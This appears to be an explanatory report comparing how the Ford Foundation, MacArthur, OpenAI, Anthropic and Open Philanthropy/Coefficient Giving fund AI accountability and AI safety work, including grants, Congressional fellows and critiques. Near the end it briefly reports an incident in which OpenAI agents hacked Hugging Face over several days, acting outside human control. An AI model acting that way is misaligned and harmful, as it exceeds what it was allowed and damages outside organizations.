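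Goldberg came from Google, where she led research and development for eight years at Jigsaw, a unit that builds free and open-source technology, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). Gebru and Whittaker also worked at Google, so her background is a poor guide to how she will treat the companies.

Gerken is a constitutional lawyer who left Yale Law School to succeed Darren Walker. Her decisions matter most to these grantees because Ford has funded all four and she is reorganizing nearly everything it does.

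### Ford's new strategy

On October 22, 2026, Ford announced its biggest change of direction since 2015. In *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*, Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Gerken wants to counter the rise of both autocracy and inequality, which she thinks reinforce each other. She argues that Ford cannot achieve its other goals without working elections and the rule of law.

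Ford will divide its grants among seven areas, none of which has technology in its name: racial justice, gender equality, safety and justice, inclusive economies, global cooperation, information as a public good, and the rule of law and democratic governance.

That leaves the future of the Technology and Society program unclear. Ford says some programs will end but has declined to say which of its more than 2,300 grantees will lose funding. Nick Turner, its executive vice president for programs, said it was "too early to say".

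Much of the program's work could fit under the new headings. Research on disinformation could go under information as a public good, studies of AI in the workplace under inclusive economies, and work on police use of facial recognition under safety and justice. But if the work were divided, a group like AI Now, which covers labor, climate and government, might have to persuade officers in two or three programs who know less about AI than the ones it deals with today. Ford's membership of Humanity AI, which is due to run until 2030, suggests it will at least keep spending on AI.

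The answer should come during 2027, when Ford will publish its strategies one area at a time. In January its program staff will move into three units, one to design the strategies, one to make grants during the transition, and one to close areas of work, according to The NonProfit Times' *Ford Foundation Unveils 7-Point Funding Realignment* (2026). Gerken decided not to pause grantmaking, saying a pause "would be a sin at a moment like this".

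Ford expects to give about $700 million in 2027, though a spokesperson said the figure could rise. The NonProfit Times puts Ford's average annual giving at $973 million. The two figures may not be comparable, because the higher one includes "other gifts" as well as grants, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean a steep cut.

Ford also plans to make its grants larger and longer (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*). Spread evenly, $700 million would give 2,300 grantees about $304,000 each, slightly less than AI Now's latest grant. Unless its budget grows, Ford will have to fund fewer grantees to make larger grants.

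### Longer grants, but for whom?

In November 2026 the Ford Foundation promised to spend at least half of its annual program grant budget on general operating support that lasts three to five years. If that applied to the whole $700 million, it would come to at least $350 million a year. From 2028 Ford will also spend 5 percent of its program budget helping organizations with things like finances, legal support and digital security, eight times what it sets aside now.

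Ford was already giving flexible money to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI Now, but not always for long enough to count under the new rule. The Algorithmic Justice League's three-year and five-year core grants would count toward the new minimum. DAIR's two grants would not, because each ran for less than three years. Neither would AI Now's one-year grant of November 2025, which was due to run out at about the time Ford made its promise.

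The promise applies to Ford's budget as a whole, not to any particular grantee, as Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) points out. Ford has also not given a start date. A group could still receive a one-year project grant, or a final grant as its program closes.

Ford's history is a reason for some caution. BUILD, its $2 billion program of long and flexible grants, closed shortly before Gerken arrived. Turner says its methods are now part of "the DNA of all of our grantmaking". One grantee, the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it heard about the closure secondhand, long before anyone at Ford got in touch. An evaluation commissioned by Ford found that some BUILD grantees struggled to keep up their improvements after the first grant ended, especially if Ford did not fund them again.

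### Political pressure

President Trump's administration has withheld federal money from nonprofits and threatened to investigate them, and his allies in Congress have called for federal inquiries. When Trump ordered a crackdown in 2025 on what he called "left-wing terrorism", he named the philanthropists George Soros of Open Society and Reid Hoffman, who had backed the 2017 AI fund. Vice President JD Vance called Ford and similar foundations "cancers on American society" in 2021, while he was running for the Senate.

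Conservative critics of the Ford Foundation have treated Henry Ford II's 1976 resignation from its board ever since as proof that its staff had abandoned the donor's intentions, according to The Art of Association's *Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation*. In response, Gerken insists that Ford's work on elections and the rule of law is nonpartisan, but she refuses to give up its more contested causes. She doubled the immigration budget in 2026 and said of such work, "Not everyone is staying. We are staying."

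The pressure seems to have pushed the funders toward defending democracy. In May 2026, Open Society pledged $300 million, its largest new commitment, to defend democratic rights. Ford has committed $80 million this year to groups that safeguard election results, several times the 2021 budget of its entire technology program. Open Society is absent from Humanity AI, but that does not prove it has left the field, since it was still supporting AI Now and Data & Society in 2024.

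Accountability organizations can argue that this spending should include them. Sanjiv Rao, a vice president of Democracy Fund, argues that any group that rallies its community around a shared concern is doing pro-democracy work. AI Civics and its library meetings would easily qualify under that definition, but it would be harder to argue that a technical audit of a hiring algorithm does.

The pressure also weakens the protection of having several funders, because the government could target several liberal foundations at once.

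### Money from OpenAI

Companies are also offering nonprofits money. On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm of the company behind ChatGPT, announced $50 million for 163 organizations across the United States, an average of about $307,000 each. It had launched a first fund of the same size in 2025. Together, the two funds total $100 million, as much as all ten Humanity AI foundations combined would spend in an average year.

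OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes grants for community services, the arts and local journalism. The recipients include a legal aid office in Bakersfield, a jazz workshop in Nashville, and Honolulu Civil Beat, a newsroom that uses AI to search state legislative records. Most of the recipients do not study the harms of AI, and AI Now's policy against corporate donors would presumably prevent it from accepting such a grant. OpenAI is competing more directly for the local groups that Humanity AI hoped to reach, and it announced its grants while Humanity AI's open call was still taking applications.

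The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI products or none. These terms address the suspicion that OpenAI is paying charities to become its customers, but not Gebru's worry about antagonizing a donor.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has made nonprofits an offer of this kind. Its $150 million Claude Corps program provides them with trained staff, grants and AI tools. Varela cited the program in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* in August 2026 and asked whether such offers are too good to be true. The risk to independence is fairly small for a legal aid office, since its job doesn't involve criticizing AI companies. Newsrooms are more exposed, because they may have to report on the company that is helping to pay their staff. Humanity AI's funders also pay for journalism. In 2026, MacArthur and the pooled fund gave the Pulitzer Center a combined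 $1.5 million, including $1 million for its network of reporters who investigate AI.

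## How Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants differ

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, a year after Ford and MacArthur first gave to Data & Society. It had started as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

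The couple plan to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. By November 2025, Open Philanthropy had helped them give more than $4 billion to causes that also include malaria vaccines, housing and farm animals. It then renamed itself Coefficient Giving to better reflect its role as a funder and adviser with many donors, and turned its programs into funds that other donors can support, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Good Ventures is still the dominant funder. Other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the organization directed in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

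Alexander Berger is chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen, the president, oversees work on global catastrophic risks. Claire Zabel leads a team planning for the possibility that transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives within a few years. Luke Muehlhauser runs AI governance and international policy. He also handled US policy until July 2026, when Caleb Watney arrived from a think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported early on, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

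### More than $1 billion in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. The 2024 and 2025 commitments total $519 million, slightly more than the ten Humanity AI foundations have promised over five years.

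These totals cover different things. Humanity AI's $500 million includes work on education and the arts. Coefficient Giving's three categories don't explicitly include policy, so its full AI budget may be larger than these figures. It also makes two- or three-year grants and seems to count them in full when it commits the money, so $1 billion in commitments doesn't mean it will spend $1 billion in 2026.

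Berger's letter gives lower figures, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, because they cover only the technical AI safety team. The budget more than tripled by this count and roughly doubled by the broader one. Comparing the letter's 2024 figure with the broader 2025 figure would wrongly suggest that it grew more than sevenfold.

The speed of the latest increase seems to have surprised even the organization. In March 2026, Berger warned that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. In a later update, the organization said that powerful AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected. It also anticipates many new donors and wants grantees to expand before those donors' money arrives.

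Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, while groups working on AI's effects on society are short of money. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports a record 325 proposals in 2025, when the fund distributed €2.4 million. Split equally among all the proposals, that would have been about €7,400 each.

### How it chooses what to fund

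Coefficient Giving compares causes before it commits money to any of them. It uses three tests:

- importance, or how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply
- neglectedness, or how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts
- tractability, or how much further progress philanthropic money could bring

Open Philanthropy's case for funding AI safety starts with competition between companies. A company that builds a more capable system is rewarded immediately, while the risks are "usually uncertain, distant, and imposed on others". Companies therefore spend too little on safety, and a donor who doesn't need a profit can fill the gap.

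Ford starts from inequality and funds technology work that bears on it. A biased hiring system matters to Ford because it shuts people out of jobs, and it matters even if other funders already know about the problem.

The two approaches look more alike once a funder has picked its cause. Coefficient Giving says formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less useful for goals that are hard to measure, such as reducing the chance of catastrophe. Its staff rank possible grants and compare them qualitatively, so a safety group depends on a program officer's judgment much as an accountability group does.

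Coefficient Giving's choice of cause still excludes a lot of work on AI. Its call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, prioritized risks including "the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI", according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Another copy, on the grant directory Granted AI, shows that the call excluded governance work that was not likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks. Applicants could disagree with the staff, and were welcome to apply if they did, but even an excellent study of bias in credit scoring would probably have been ineligible.

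### Matched grants

The table pairs some of Open Philanthropy's best-known grants with flexible grants to accountability organizations. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount and length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million, 3 years | $10 million |
| 2017 | MacArthur | AI Now | $1.5 million, 4 years 3 months | $353,000 |
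| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million, 5 years | $11 million |
| 2021 | Ford | DAIR | $1 million, about 2.5 years | $400,000 |
| 2023 | Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $1.33 million, 3 years | $443,000 |

CSET and DAIR make the best comparison because both were new research institutes. Open Philanthropy gave CSET about 15 times what five foundations together gave DAIR. CSET's $11 million a year was not far below the $14 million that Ford's whole technology program had for 118 grantees in 2021.

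Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to give officials good advice before demands for action on AI grew. It worried that national security officials were too focused on staying ahead in technology, and that this could cause accidents or an arms race. It also valued the center's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

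A later Open Philanthropy grant of $42 million brought CSET's total funding to over $100 million, according to the center. The two grants come to $97 million, so CSET depended on one donor far more than any of the four accountability organizations appears to. Gebru's fear of antagonizing a funder would apply more strongly to CSET.

Some safety grantees started with little money. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, which was close to the $212,000 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League that year. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger presents MATS as proof that the benefits of early grants compound, and he discloses that his wife joined its staff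 in December 2025.

Coefficient Giving now makes much larger grants. Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization under Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, a technical lab, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

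Most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grantees do technical research, train people or advise governments. The accountability funders also support some research that companies could use, but their grantees more often investigate companies, campaign against particular systems or organize the people affected.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant in March 2017, two months after the $27 million ethics fund launched. The grant to this one AI developer was larger than the total the fund planned to give across a whole field.

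OpenAI was then a nonprofit, but it mainly worked on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk.

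The announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz acquired a stake in it. In 2025 he moved that stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of conflicts of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

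Accountability groups have had company ties too. For example, a Microsoft gift launched Data & Society, a research institute that would study the industry. Open Philanthropy instead gave charitable money to a developer in the hope of changing it from within. AI Now's refusal of corporate donations reflects a very different view of how much can be gained by getting close to companies.

### Fellows in Congress

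In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation in the Senate each had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal's office had another, who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries.

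Critics said Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest, since it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and was paying people who could influence the rules for both. They also said the fellows' network pushed Congress to focus on long-term risks instead of "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical expertise and places them in government. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked briefly at OpenAI and helped launch CSET. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had run the program independently even while Open Philanthropy incubated it. He said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets each fellow and host office decide what the fellow works on, and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular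 policy outcomes. He mentioned one fellow who worked on auditing AI tools for equity, a subject any of the six funders might have supported.

Horizon's policy is stricter than a general promise of independence, but it doesn't end its dependence on one fortune. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, and Zwetsloot said Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. Yet Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

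The evidence for the distraction complaint is weaker. Lazzaro's summary doesn't identify any rule that a fellow delayed or weakened. The critics could have found some support in Open Philanthropy's explanation of the CSET grant, where it worried that regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". Open Philanthropy wrote that in 2019, before ChatGPT and the debate that Congress was having by 2023.

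The Washington Examiner took up the criticism in 2025 but focused mainly on Horizon fellows' work on controls that limit exports of advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, so this work makes it harder to argue that the fellows were protecting the industry. Nine fellows were in Republican congressional offices and six were in Democratic ones.

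Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight still called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described the fellows as AI industry staff. That description is overstated because Horizon's main funder was a foundation, though the foundation's donor had an interest in Anthropic. Accountability organizations have also sent people into government, including three AI Now leaders who advised the Federal Trade Commission.

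### An argument about where the ideas came from

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a more fundamental attack in the journal First Monday. They wanted to explain why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They traced the goal to a group of ideologies they called TESCREAL. One of these is effective altruism, the movement to do the most good per dollar, and Moskovitz has publicly identified with it.

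Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and that its discriminatory attitudes remain common in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized people and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can write safety protocols for those.

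The unattractive history behind warnings about advanced AI matters if it explains whose interests the field overlooks, but it doesn't establish whether such AI could escape human control. The point about accountability is stronger, and the OpenAI grant supports it, because a charity worried about AI paid $30 million to a developer that was advancing it. Open Philanthropy would answer that someone was going to build the technology and that a board seat offered a chance to make it safer. Neither side can easily show what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

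### The complaint in reverse

People who worry most about catastrophe can argue that the accountability funders neglect it. None of Humanity AI's five issue areas is about people losing control of AI, and its security area, the closest by name, covers things like driverless cars. If there is a serious chance that AI could kill or disempower everyone, leaving that out of a $500 million program is a large omission. The problems these funders do work on, such as discrimination and surveillance, would not improve in that future either.

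The usual argument for funding accountability work instead is that present harms have identifiable victims, while estimates of extinction risk rest heavily on judgment. Another argument uses Coefficient Giving's own test of neglectedness. When Open Philanthropy started in 2015, very few philanthropists thought seriously about risks from rapid AI progress. Now one funder expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in a year, and a foundation that applied the test today could reasonably decide that accountability work is more neglected. Coefficient Giving could still put safety first on importance, because a catastrophe would affect many more people.

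### Where the two sides meet

A few institutions receive money from both sources. Brookings has hosted Horizon fellows, and in 2026 it received $2 million from MacArthur. The Hewlett Foundation, which is not one of the six, helped pay for the 2017 ethics fund and has supported Data & Society. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $275,000 grant to CSET in October 2024. These overlaps are small compared with the budgets on either side, and none of the four accountability organizations is among the grantees Coefficient Giving highlights in its 2026 update.

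Some of the grants cover the same subjects. MacArthur's latest grant to AI Now pays for work on national security, which is CSET's specialty. In 2025, both AI Now and safety groups such as Encode opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The groups did not have to agree on which harms the states should address first, and their funders did not need to coordinate.

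Present and future harms are also getting harder to tell apart. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The incident involved AI systems acting outside human control, which safety researchers had long warned about, but also a company's product harming an outside organization, which is what accountability groups exist to contest.

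Both sides now also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged to spend $10 million on newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). That is nearly seven times what MacArthur and Humanity AI's pooled fund gave the Pulitzer Center in 2026, though the Tarbell money covers a longer period. A newsroom that took money from both sides might have to cover a dispute between its own funders.
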